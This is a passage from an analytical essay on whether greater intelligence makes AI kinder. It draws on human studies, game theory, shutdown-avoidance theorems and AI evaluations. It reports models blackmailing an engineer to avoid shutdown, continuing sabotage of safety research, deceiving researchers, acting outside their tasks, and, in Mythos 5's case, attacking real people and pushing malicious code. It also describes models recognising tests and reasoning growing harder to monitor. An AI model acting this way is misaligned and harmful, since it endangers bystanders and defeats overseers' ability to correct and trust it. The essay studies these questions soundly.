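If the moral truth does rank other beings above us, perhaps we ought to accept that ranking and whatever fate it implies for humanity. But industry leaders have not been telling people this, and Son did not say it to President Lee.

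### Models that learn from human writing

The argument so far leaves out how a superintelligence would be made. Companies build their current systems by first training a language model to predict enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people, and then training it further to behave as they want. This gives optimists a better argument than any of the older ones, and it does not require moral realism.

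A nurse's diary records what morphine does and why the nurse decided to give it. A model that learns to predict such a diary picks up pharmacology and compassion, or at least the concept of compassion, from the same sentences. In terms of the formula, an engineer can no longer set the beliefs P and the values U independently, because both come from the same training process and the same body of writing, which is full of human concerns. *Against Coercion* includes among its routes to "natural alignment" the possibility that an AI might adopt the moral values that evolved in humans as part of its own view of the world.

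The point weakens some of the older fears considerably. In 2012 Bostrom could reasonably say that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. With today's methods, the sand-counter might well be harder to build. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that language models show consistently high moral understanding, which makes them less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction, so critics cannot just assume that a superintelligence would misread its orders. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on dilemmas from science fiction, suggests that its results challenge the orthogonality thesis, because general intelligence seems to bring common sense. The results deserve some weight as evidence about what is likely, but they do not challenge the thesis as a claim about what is possible, since no number of well-behaved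 models could show that a badly behaved one cannot exist.

Bostrom's 2012 paper contains a precedent for the optimistic view. He allowed that people might predict an AI's motives "through inheritance" if its makers had copied it from a human brain, but warned that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt its values. A language model inherits what people wrote down, which is much less than a brain scan would capture.

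Human writing includes nurses' diaries, but also con artists' patter and torturers' manuals, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue all of them. Learning from this writing therefore produces a thorough knowledge of what people value, which belongs mostly to P. This knowledge, like Agent A's perfect understanding of the residents, does not by itself determine which of the many characters in the text, if any, will supply the U that governs the system's actions.

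That depends on the later training, where a lot can go wrong. If developers reward a model for completing tasks, they strengthen whatever tendencies help it do so, and these may not include the scruples in the original text. Despite its doubts about the alarming scenarios, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* accepts that goals may misgeneralise to some degree when a system meets situations unlike those of its training, and a superintelligence would meet many such situations. It also acknowledges that misaligned goals may be hard to detect, since a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to reveal it.

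Häggström, crediting Stuart Armstrong, suggests thinking of an AI's goals as moving through a space of possible goals as the AI reflects on them. Under the orthogonality thesis, the goals could settle almost anywhere, while under the Moral Realism Tall Order, every sufficiently intelligent mind would settle at the same point. There might instead be several such points, some good for people and some terrible. The developers' task in alignment would then be to start the system close enough to a good one that further reflection leads it there.

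Training on human text probably starts an AI closer to good values than starting from nothing would. Whether that is close enough, and whether further training moves the system closer or further away, depends on the training methods and has to be measured. Greater intelligence alone does not settle either question. Son's later advice to teach AI agents right from wrong is much more consistent with this than his confidence that AI would not be "that foolish".

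## Evidence on intelligence and kindness in people and in AI models

The orthogonality thesis allows that intelligence and kindness can go together in practice, as height and weight do, even if neither guarantees the other. Whether they do is an empirical question. Economists and psychologists have long compared how more and less intelligent people behave, and testers can now compare one generation of AI models with the next. The human evidence is more extensive and cleaner, but it covers a tiny range of ability compared with the gap Son described to President Lee. The evidence on models is more relevant but much harder to interpret.

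### Generosity in people

The best human evidence for the optimists comes from Sweden. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) compared the cognitive ability of 1.2 million people with official data on whether they gave to charity, voted and owned eco-friendly cars. More intelligent people were more likely to do each. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), an extra standard deviation of intelligence, about 15 IQ points, raised the likelihood of giving to charity by 40 per cent, of voting by 31 per cent and of owning such a car by 14 per cent.

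Elinder and Erixson tested whether clever people give and vote more because they grew up in homes that encourage it. They compared twins, who share a family background and much or all of their genes. The associations stayed strong within twin pairs, so upbringing probably does not explain them.

This is substantial evidence that intelligence is related to decent behaviour among humans, but it is less useful for predicting how a machine would behave. Elinder and Erixson treat income, education and family situation as possible links between intelligence and good conduct. Income, at least, has an obvious role, since people who earn more can give money away more easily. A superintelligence would not become kinder by earning more. All three behaviours also require fairly little sacrifice, and none of them involves giving up power over somebody else.

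The trend also could not continue very far. Suppose a fifth of people of average intelligence give to charity, and the proportion rises by 40 per cent with each standard deviation of intelligence. At five standard deviations above average, 108 per cent of people would give. The relationship has to change before that point, and data on humans cannot show how.

Research on unpleasant personalities is less encouraging. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found that intelligence had no meaningful relationship with psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Intelligence did have a small negative correlation with one component of psychopathy, the one that covers an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle more than coldness towards others.

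More intelligent Swedes give more to charity, yet more intelligent people in general are about as manipulative and self-absorbed as anyone else. These results are compatible because giving and voting depend on money, planning and information as well as goodwill, and intelligence could help people with the first three without changing their goodwill. This is only one reading, but it fits the evidence at least as well as the idea that intelligence makes people kinder.

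### Cooperation between people who will meet again

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn more by betraying a partner who cooperates. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) put subjects into groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar, and had them play the game repeatedly. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), both kinds of group began with similar cooperation rates. The rate then rose until almost everyone cooperated in the more intelligent groups, but fell in the less intelligent ones.

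The researchers also formed groups by personality. Agreeableness, the trait nearest to everyday kindness, raised cooperation only for a while, whereas the effect of intelligence lasted. This suggests that something other than niceness sustained cooperation.

A little algebra shows what it probably was. Say that each player earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and that a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the victim with 0. After each round there is a probability δ that the game continues. A player who cooperates throughout, with a partner who does the same, can expect

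3 / (1 − δ)

points in total. If the player betrays the partner in the first round and the partner never cooperates again, the expected total is

5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation earns more points whenever δ is above one half. A player needs some foresight to see this, because the 5 points are available now and the losses come later. Intelligent players are presumably better at seeing it, and Proto and colleagues found that intelligence mattered most in games where players had to weigh a short-run gain against long-run losses.

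The calculation relies on the partner's ability to retaliate. If the partner can neither retaliate nor leave, and must keep cooperating, the stronger player can collect 5 points every round. The total is then 5 / (1 − δ), which exceeds the 3 / (1 − δ) from mutual cooperation whatever the value of δ. A farsighted player who would cooperate with an equal therefore does better by exploiting this partner, and a cleverer player will notice this sooner.

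The stronger player might still cooperate out of concern for the weaker one. If it values each of the partner's points at *w* of its own, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* a round and exploiting is worth 5, so it cooperates when *w* is more than two thirds. A smaller *w* would be enough if it gave up fewer points by cooperating. But the experiments give no evidence that intelligence raises *w*.

A follow-up experiment comes closer to the case of unequal minds. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about both partners' cognitive ability before they played. This markedly reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players cooperated less once they knew their partner was of lower ability. In another game, two people gained by coordinating but each preferred a different outcome. When the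 two outcomes were nearly equal in value, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred, which reduced coordination.

The more intelligent players were probably being guarded rather than cruel. Lambrecht and colleagues describe them as trusting their partners less, which would make sense if they expected those partners to blunder. The gap in intelligence was also only between ordinary people, who could still hurt each other's earnings. Even so, the result goes against the reassurance, because intelligent people cooperated best when they did not know they were more intelligent than their partners, and a superintelligence would know.

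### Models that reason before they answer

Some language models answer at once, while others first write out a chain of reasoning, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming. If better thinking led to better conduct, the reasoning models should be more generous. Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested this with economic games about cooperation and punishing people who do not cooperate. In one game, each player can keep some points or put them in a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. The group earns most if everybody contributes, but each player earns most by keeping the points and taking a share of everyone else's.

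OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, contributed 96 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Li and Shirado also compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of DeepSeek, Claude and Google's Gemini, and found that overall, reasoning made models less cooperative and less willing to enforce norms. When the games lasted many rounds, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

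This last result is the opposite of what Proto and colleagues found in people. The human players used their intelligence to see that cooperation would benefit them over time, while the models seem to have reasoned their way to the selfish move and kept making it, which left them worse off. This may be because developers train reasoning models on problems with correct answers, and the textbook answer to a one-round game of this kind is to keep the points. A model may have treated the game as an exam question about game theory, in which case its answer would be weak evidence of how it treats people.

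The paper's title comes from experiments by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who concluded that people give more when they decide quickly and less when they stop to think. Valerio Capraro and Giorgia Cococcioni later found that people under extreme time pressure became more selfish, which complicates that conclusion. The experiments count against the simple claim that more reasoning produces more kindness, and they are among the few to test it at all directly. They don't show that thinking makes minds greedy in general.

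### Conduct from one generation of models to the next

Comparisons between generations of AI models give mixed results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested AI models with fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with access to email learns that an engineer who is having an affair is about to shut it down, and the test is whether the AI blackmails the engineer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that successive models have done much better on this test.

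The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used a different method. It places a model partway through a job in which sabotage of AI safety research is already under way and records whether the model continues the sabotage. The models it tested this way included Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI had found significantly better at simulated cyber-attacks than earlier models. In September 2026, AISI also published results on how often, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks that went beyond its instructions. OpenAI had itself tested whether that model broke restrictions.

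| Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 against later Claude models, blackmail test | Up to 96 per cent for Opus 4; never since Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic |
| Four Claude models, continuing sabotage | Mythos Preview 7 per cent, Sonnet 4.6 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 3 per cent, Opus 4.7 never | AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra against earlier OpenAI models, simulated attacks | The newer model attacked more often | AISI |
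| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol, breaking restrictions | The newer model did so less often | OpenAI |

These results show no single trend. The optimists' best evidence is the fall in blackmail from 96 per cent to zero, which is too large to dismiss. In the sabotage test, however, a very capable model did worst and another recent one did best. The two findings on GPT-6 Astra point in opposite directions, perhaps because "breaking restrictions" and "attacking in a simulation" are different behaviours, and a model could improve on one while getting worse on the other.

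OpenAI's next model is a clearer example of conduct failing to keep up with ability. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and acted outside the scope of its tasks.

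The company did notice the problem and hold the model back, as an optimist can fairly point out. This supports testing models, but it does little to support the view that intelligence brings good conduct, because if that view were right, the problem should not have arisen.

Some people who know the models well still think highly of their values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025), considered most current models "pretty well aligned". He thought he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would want. Claude 3 Opus was his favourite model, although it was more than a year and a half old by then and newer models were far more capable. He remained very worried about future systems.

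### A model that knew better

The most informative case so far began as an accident in July 2026, when AISI was testing how well AI models could hack a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. Several times, models took action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that no harm resulted but still called it a serious incident. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 deceptively tried to get harmful code into a real software project.

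AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 test runs, 10 of which included unsanctioned action. It attributes 17 of the 19 separate actions to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. If both counts cover the same tests, the other models did so in one of their 79 runs.

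AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation to find out why it had happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They also found that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers told the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

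These experiments offer unusually direct evidence on the philosophical argument about moral motivation. The reassurance holds only if moral knowledge leads to moral action, but the model could give the correct moral judgement when asked and then act against it. The imaginary Agent A was similar, since it would have passed an ethics exam and still taken the residents' electricity.

In some runs, the model may simply have been mistaken. If it believed that its targets were simulated, it thought it was hurting nobody, and its values might have been fine. But the mistake was suspiciously convenient, because the evidence did not support it and it permitted exactly what the model needed to do to finish its task. Anthropic found the same pattern in a separate group of incidents, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread signs that it was on the real internet. The company called this "biased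 reasoning" and listed it beside recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. People reason the same way when they want something badly, and greater intelligence can make them better at finding excuses.

Motivational internalists, who hold that sincere moral judgements always motivate, could also defend their view by saying that the model may never have sincerely judged the attack wrong and only produced the words that people usually produce when asked. But then optimists could not cite models' good scores on tests of moral understanding as evidence of good values, because correct answers to moral questions would not show that a model sincerely holds moral views.

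The same investigation also found some evidence for the optimists' view. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario even though they are more capable, so a developer can evidently produce a stronger model that behaves better than its predecessor. This is evidence about what is likely, which is more than Son offered in Seoul, but its value depends on what caused the improvement. AISI found that the newer models' output also more often included statements that the model was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible.

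### Three explanations for better behaviour

Newer models might behave better because they are more intelligent, because their developers have trained them better, or because they can detect when somebody is watching. Only the first explanation would support the claim that a smarter mind will be kinder.

Researchers have used training to change a model's conduct while leaving its intelligence much the same, which is good evidence that training matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then tested them on fictional dilemmas that offered a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

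| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar material, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of that improved material | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people who face dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

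Examples of good behaviour helped only a little by themselves but a great deal when they included good reasons. The training on advice is the most impressive, because it worked with one twenty-eighth of the material and no scenes of an AI facing temptation. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

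These results fit the hopeful view that models can learn values from human writing, and moral reasons seem to help them do so. But somebody had to select and rewrite those reasons. The untrained copy was about as intelligent as the others, yet it misbehaved in more than a fifth of cases. Kutasov and colleagues mention that they used Sonnet 4 to write much of their training material because Opus 4, a larger and more capable model of the same generation, was more prone to this kind of misconduct.

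*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) separates training from capability in a similar way. In the study, AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery, in a target model. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the model's general ability. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and beat methods from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

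It is less certain how far such improvements spread. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those it had trained on. Sonnet 4 also behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

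Optimists should worry most about the explanation that models recognise tests. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, its good record predicts little about what it will do when it has real power. Partly for this reason, OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that observing no failures does not establish reliability. AISI gives a similar warning about its sabotage results.

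Recognising a test can also make conduct worse. Mythos 5 attacked partly because it reasoned that its targets were not real, so a model that recognises a simulation may conclude that nothing it does there matters. Rates of misconduct in tests might therefore understate or overstate the danger, though Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

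Until recently, testers could read a model's written reasoning to see whether it suspected it was being tested, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Test recognition can't explain all of the improvement. Anthropic finished the first stage of training for the models in *Teaching Claude Why* before it published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have been trained on accounts of it, although they might still have recognized it as contrived. Recognition alone also doesn't easily explain why copies of one model behaved so differently after different kinds of training. On present evidence, better training probably accounts for a good part of the improvement and test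 recognition for an unknown part, and there is little sign that intelligence alone contributed.

A more capable model may also understand the reasons in its training better and apply them more widely, so that the same lessons improve it more. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements in every production model they applied their methods to, from Opus 4.5 onwards. But they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and they say the methods might become less effective as models grow more capable.

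### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could separate these explanations by varying all three causes independently. They would start with a family of models of different sizes that had learned from the same text, and give each size several amounts of alignment training, including none. They would then put every model through the same dilemmas in versions that ranged from an obvious exercise to something indistinguishable from ordinary work. If *m* is the probability that a model misbehaves, the results might fit an equation such as

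log(*m* / (1 − *m*)) = *a* + *bC* + *cT* + *dR* + *eCT*

where *C* is capability, *T* is the amount of alignment training, and *R* is how easily the model can recognise the test. The left-hand side rises as misconduct becomes more likely.

If smarter minds are kinder, *b* will be negative, meaning that more capable models misbehave less even with no alignment training and no sign that they are being tested. If training is what matters, *c* will be clearly negative and *b* will be near zero or positive. A negative *e* would mean that more capable models benefit more from the same training. If models behave well mostly because they think they are being tested, *d* will be negative, and the apparent benefits of capability and training will shrink in the versions that look most like real work.

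Some of the dilemmas should involve people who couldn't retaliate or find out what the model had done. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell a model that cooperates out of prudence from one that cares. The repeated games with human players have the same problem.

Capability and training are fairly easy to vary, at least for a company with a large budget. Recognition of an artificial situation is much harder to vary, because the most capable models are also the best at it and may not write down that they have noticed. Researchers would have to inspect a model's internal activity for signs of this recognition, as Lindsey's team is trying to do, or draw their scenarios from records of real use. They would also need to give the models with no alignment training enough ordinary instruction to carry out a task, and that instruction might affect their behavior.

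Even a clearly negative *b* would describe only the models in the experiment. Son's claim is about a system far more intelligent than any of them, and a trend fitted to five sizes of present-day model could change greatly before models reached that level of intelligence.

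## The argument that AI would not want what humans need

Industry leaders argue that a superintelligence would not have to be kind to people because it would have no reason to fight them. One version of the argument is that an AI has no body to feed, so it and people have nothing to fight over. Son's remark about protein is a joking form of this. The other version is that an AI did not evolve, so it has no drive to survive or dominate.

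### What an AI would need

The argument from needs has some merit, because an AI lacks many of the needs that make animals dangerous to each other. People have always fought over farmland, fresh water and mates, and an AI has no use for most of these. It does not get cold or hungry, and it could work in a desert or in orbit, where few people live. A program paused for a year can resume where it left off.

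But an AI runs on physical computers. Making chips takes silicon, copper, scarcer metals and a lot of very pure water. Data centres take up land, and many evaporate water to keep cool. Above all, they use electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected this to more than double to about 945 by 2030.

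Running at full power all year, the 10-gigawatt data centre that Son plans in Ohio would use about 88 terawatt-hours of electricity (10 gigawatts × 8,760 hours). That is a fifth of what all the world's data centres used in 2024, and roughly what eight million American homes use in a year.

Americans are already arguing about who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. In autumn 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Technology companies want the electricity, and residents do not want to pay more for theirs. These disputes are between people, and no AI has taken a side, so they are not evidence that an AI would fight anyone for electricity. They show only that data centres and households need some of the same things, but that is enough to disprove the claim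 that there is "nothing to fight over".

All people, even enemies, need breathable air, a mild climate and soil that grows crops, which is one reason hostile governments have signed treaties to protect them. An AI would need none of these, and because oxygen corrodes metal, a machine might even be slightly better off without it. An AI that cared about people would protect the air for their sake, but one that did not would lack a reason for restraint that every human ruler has had.

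### The claim that AI lacks evolved drives

The argument from evolution is more serious. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Facebook when he wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (LeCun, 2019). They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together among primates because intelligence helped individuals to rise in the group and to reproduce. But intelligence alone, they wrote, does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured those that had them. AI systems never went through that process, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

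LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other clever animals. Orangutans live largely alone, and female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species do fight over mates. LeCun and Zador think this suggests that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

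The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the point more bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay that Shin (2023) calls a manifesto. He argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will not come to life any more than a toaster will. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026) defends a similar view. Its title refers to the film computer that begs an astronaut not to disconnect it.

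Written out, the argument is:

1. Living things want to survive and dominate because natural selection gave them those drives.
2. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
3. So an AI will have no drive to survive or dominate.
4. Something without such a drive will not resist people or try to take control from them.

There is a lot of truth in the first three lines, and HAL's fear of death in a film is no reason to assume that real machines fear it. The second line needs some qualification. Language models learn from the writing of evolved creatures who do fear death, and can imitate them. Companies also keep and build on the models that customers like and retire the rest, which is a kind of selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes LeCun's argument and begins to question it. Selection by customers is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection,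 and most dogs are friendly. But breeders tend to get the traits they select for, and AI companies are selecting for agents that get things done.

LeCun's position also fits badly with Son's. If intelligence brings no goals of its own, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis roughly implies, then more intelligence will not make a machine kinder. Whether it is kind will depend on the goals "we set". The article hardly discusses alignment, the problem of whether people can reliably set a superintelligence's goals. It cites Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, but many of Asimov's stories are about his laws going wrong.

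Even if people could set an AI's goals exactly as they liked, the fourth line would still be a mistake.

### Survival as a means

A chess program defends its king because losing the king means losing the game, not because it is afraid. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied the same reasoning to the machine itself. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

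In a talk about the paper, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot whose only goal is to play good chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It also has a reason to break into other machines, copy itself onto them and steal resources. He said that unless its designers were very careful, it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, while some adults in his audiences stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

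The word "drive" may have caused some of the trouble, because it suggests what LeCun denies. Bostrom thought it unhelpful for this reason. He pointed out that nobody would normally say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, yet most do it because failing to would interfere with many other things they want. He thought that survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and unchanged goals would be useful in the same way to agents with very different final goals. An agent that placed no value on its own survival would still have a reason to survive if its goal lay in the future, and a more intelligent agent would be more likely to notice that reason. For software, the survival of the goal may matter more than the survival of any particular machine, so an AI might accept the deletion of one copy if other copies carried on the work.

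Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster does not help here, because companies are building AI agents to make plans and carry them out, which a toaster cannot do. Such an agent does not have to be alive to detect that someone is about to interrupt it.

A better reply is that an AI has a reason to survive only until its task is done. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the delivery. That seems right, and it is a good argument for giving AI systems short, limited tasks. But customers want agents that can work alone on long projects, and a superintelligence told to cure every disease would still have a reason to survive whenever anyone tried to switch it off, because its task would be unfinished.

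### Switching off or staying on

A small calculation shows what mathematicians have added to this argument. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Call its rewards for the four end states R₀ (off), R₁, R₂ and R₃. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, treat the four rewards as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Staying on is best unless R₀ is the largest. Each of the four is equally likely to be the largest, and ties have probability zero, so

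P(staying on is best) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

If staying on led to *n* end states, the probability would be *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 99.9 per cent for a thousand. The agent stays on because doing so gives it more chances of finding something it values highly than shutting down would. The calculation doesn't depend on fear or evolution.

Counting gives the same answer. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and staying on is better in the other 18.

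In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version using Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They took any reward function and shuffled which states get which rewards. If one part of the environment offers a copy of all the options in another part, and perhaps more, then at least as many of the shuffled functions favour the larger part as favour the smaller. In this sense, an agent "tends" to go to the larger part. An off state is the smallest possible part, because an agent that enters it can never leave. Agents that maximise their average reward over the long run therefore tend to avoid being shut down.

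Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but removing the usual score. Under most ways of rewarding the player, it is still better to avoid being caught straight away, because a caught player stays on the "game over" screen, while a living one can reach thousands of other outcomes.

They also give a definition of power, as an agent's average ability to get whatever it might turn out to want from a state *s*:

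POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and V*(*s*) is the total reward from the best course of action starting there. The E means an average over the goals the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent already has, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state in the small example has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The on state, with three choices ahead, has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

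### Random goals and trained goals

Small changes to the example alter the figure of 3/4 a good deal. The table again assumes that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Version of the example | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| One off state, or a choice of three others | 75% |
| Staying on leads to one of the three at random | 50% |
| Six harmless states to choose from replace the off state | 33% |
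| Training adds 0.5 to the reward for switching off | 27% |

The second row reflects a result of Gallow's. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random. If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, nobody can predict it, because she is as likely to prefer one as the other. She becomes more predictable when she can choose again later, because she then leans towards acts that allow more choices. Survival matters only so far as it keeps choices open, and the safer act sometimes leaves her fewer choices. For example, Gallow offers Sia either a safe option that ends the game or a round of Russian roulette, after which, if she lives, she gets the same choice again. All else equal, her random desires make her more likely to choose roulette.

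Gallow finds that Sia would lean towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many cases, towards keeping her desires. But he finds no general tendency to acquire resources, improve her own mind or stay alive. He also stresses that an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, someone choosing a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly pick neither.

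The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection to the counting, and the third row shows a small example of it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents would go to Dreamland, so engineers could remove the danger by telling their AI about Dreamland. Someone might answer that a clever agent would regard all the ways of counting sheep as much the same, but that abandons the assumption that every shuffle of the rewards deserves equal attention. Without it, the theorem does not show that the agent would avoid the off switch either.

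This is a good objection to counting arguments, but it is much weaker against Omohundro's argument, which doesn't involve counting. His robot resists being turned off because it can't play chess when it is off, and it can't play chess in Dreamland either.

The fourth row matters most in practice, because developers train AI systems and do not draw their goals out of a hat. If training adds a bonus *b* to the reward for switching off, the chance that switching off is best rises from 1/4 to

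*b* + (1 − *b*⁴)/4,

which is about 73 per cent when *b* is 0.5. Nor does a large number of alternatives overwhelm the bonus. With a thousand other end states, switching off would still be best about half the time, compared with once in a thousand without the bonus. (This relies on rewards having an upper limit. Without one, enough alternatives could swamp any fixed bonus.)

Thorstad makes the same point with an example in which he would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to these acts would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, far more ways of shuffling the values would make him wicked than decent. But his decency owes a lot to his upbringing, so it need not be luck, and training could likewise make an AI decent. Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a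 good reward function, but they thought it might still be hard to find one that does not encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. Their proofs cover only agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe.

Later work has tried to close the gap. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) about agents that learn their goals. Many different goals can fit the same training, and an agent that has learned one of them is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* still advises caution about applying such results to trained systems. For example, the bonus in the fourth row would help only if it carried over to situations outside training, and the evidence on today's models is that good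 training often carries over poorly.

### How much power an agent would want

Thorstad also objects that wanting some power is different from wanting all of it. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires the claim that many AI systems would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal arguments establish it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the general point. They observe that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

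The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a position in between. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it could bring about and how reliably it could do so. Survival almost always widens that range, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose survival over destruction, other things being equal. If an option widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly take it, and will run at least a small risk to get it.

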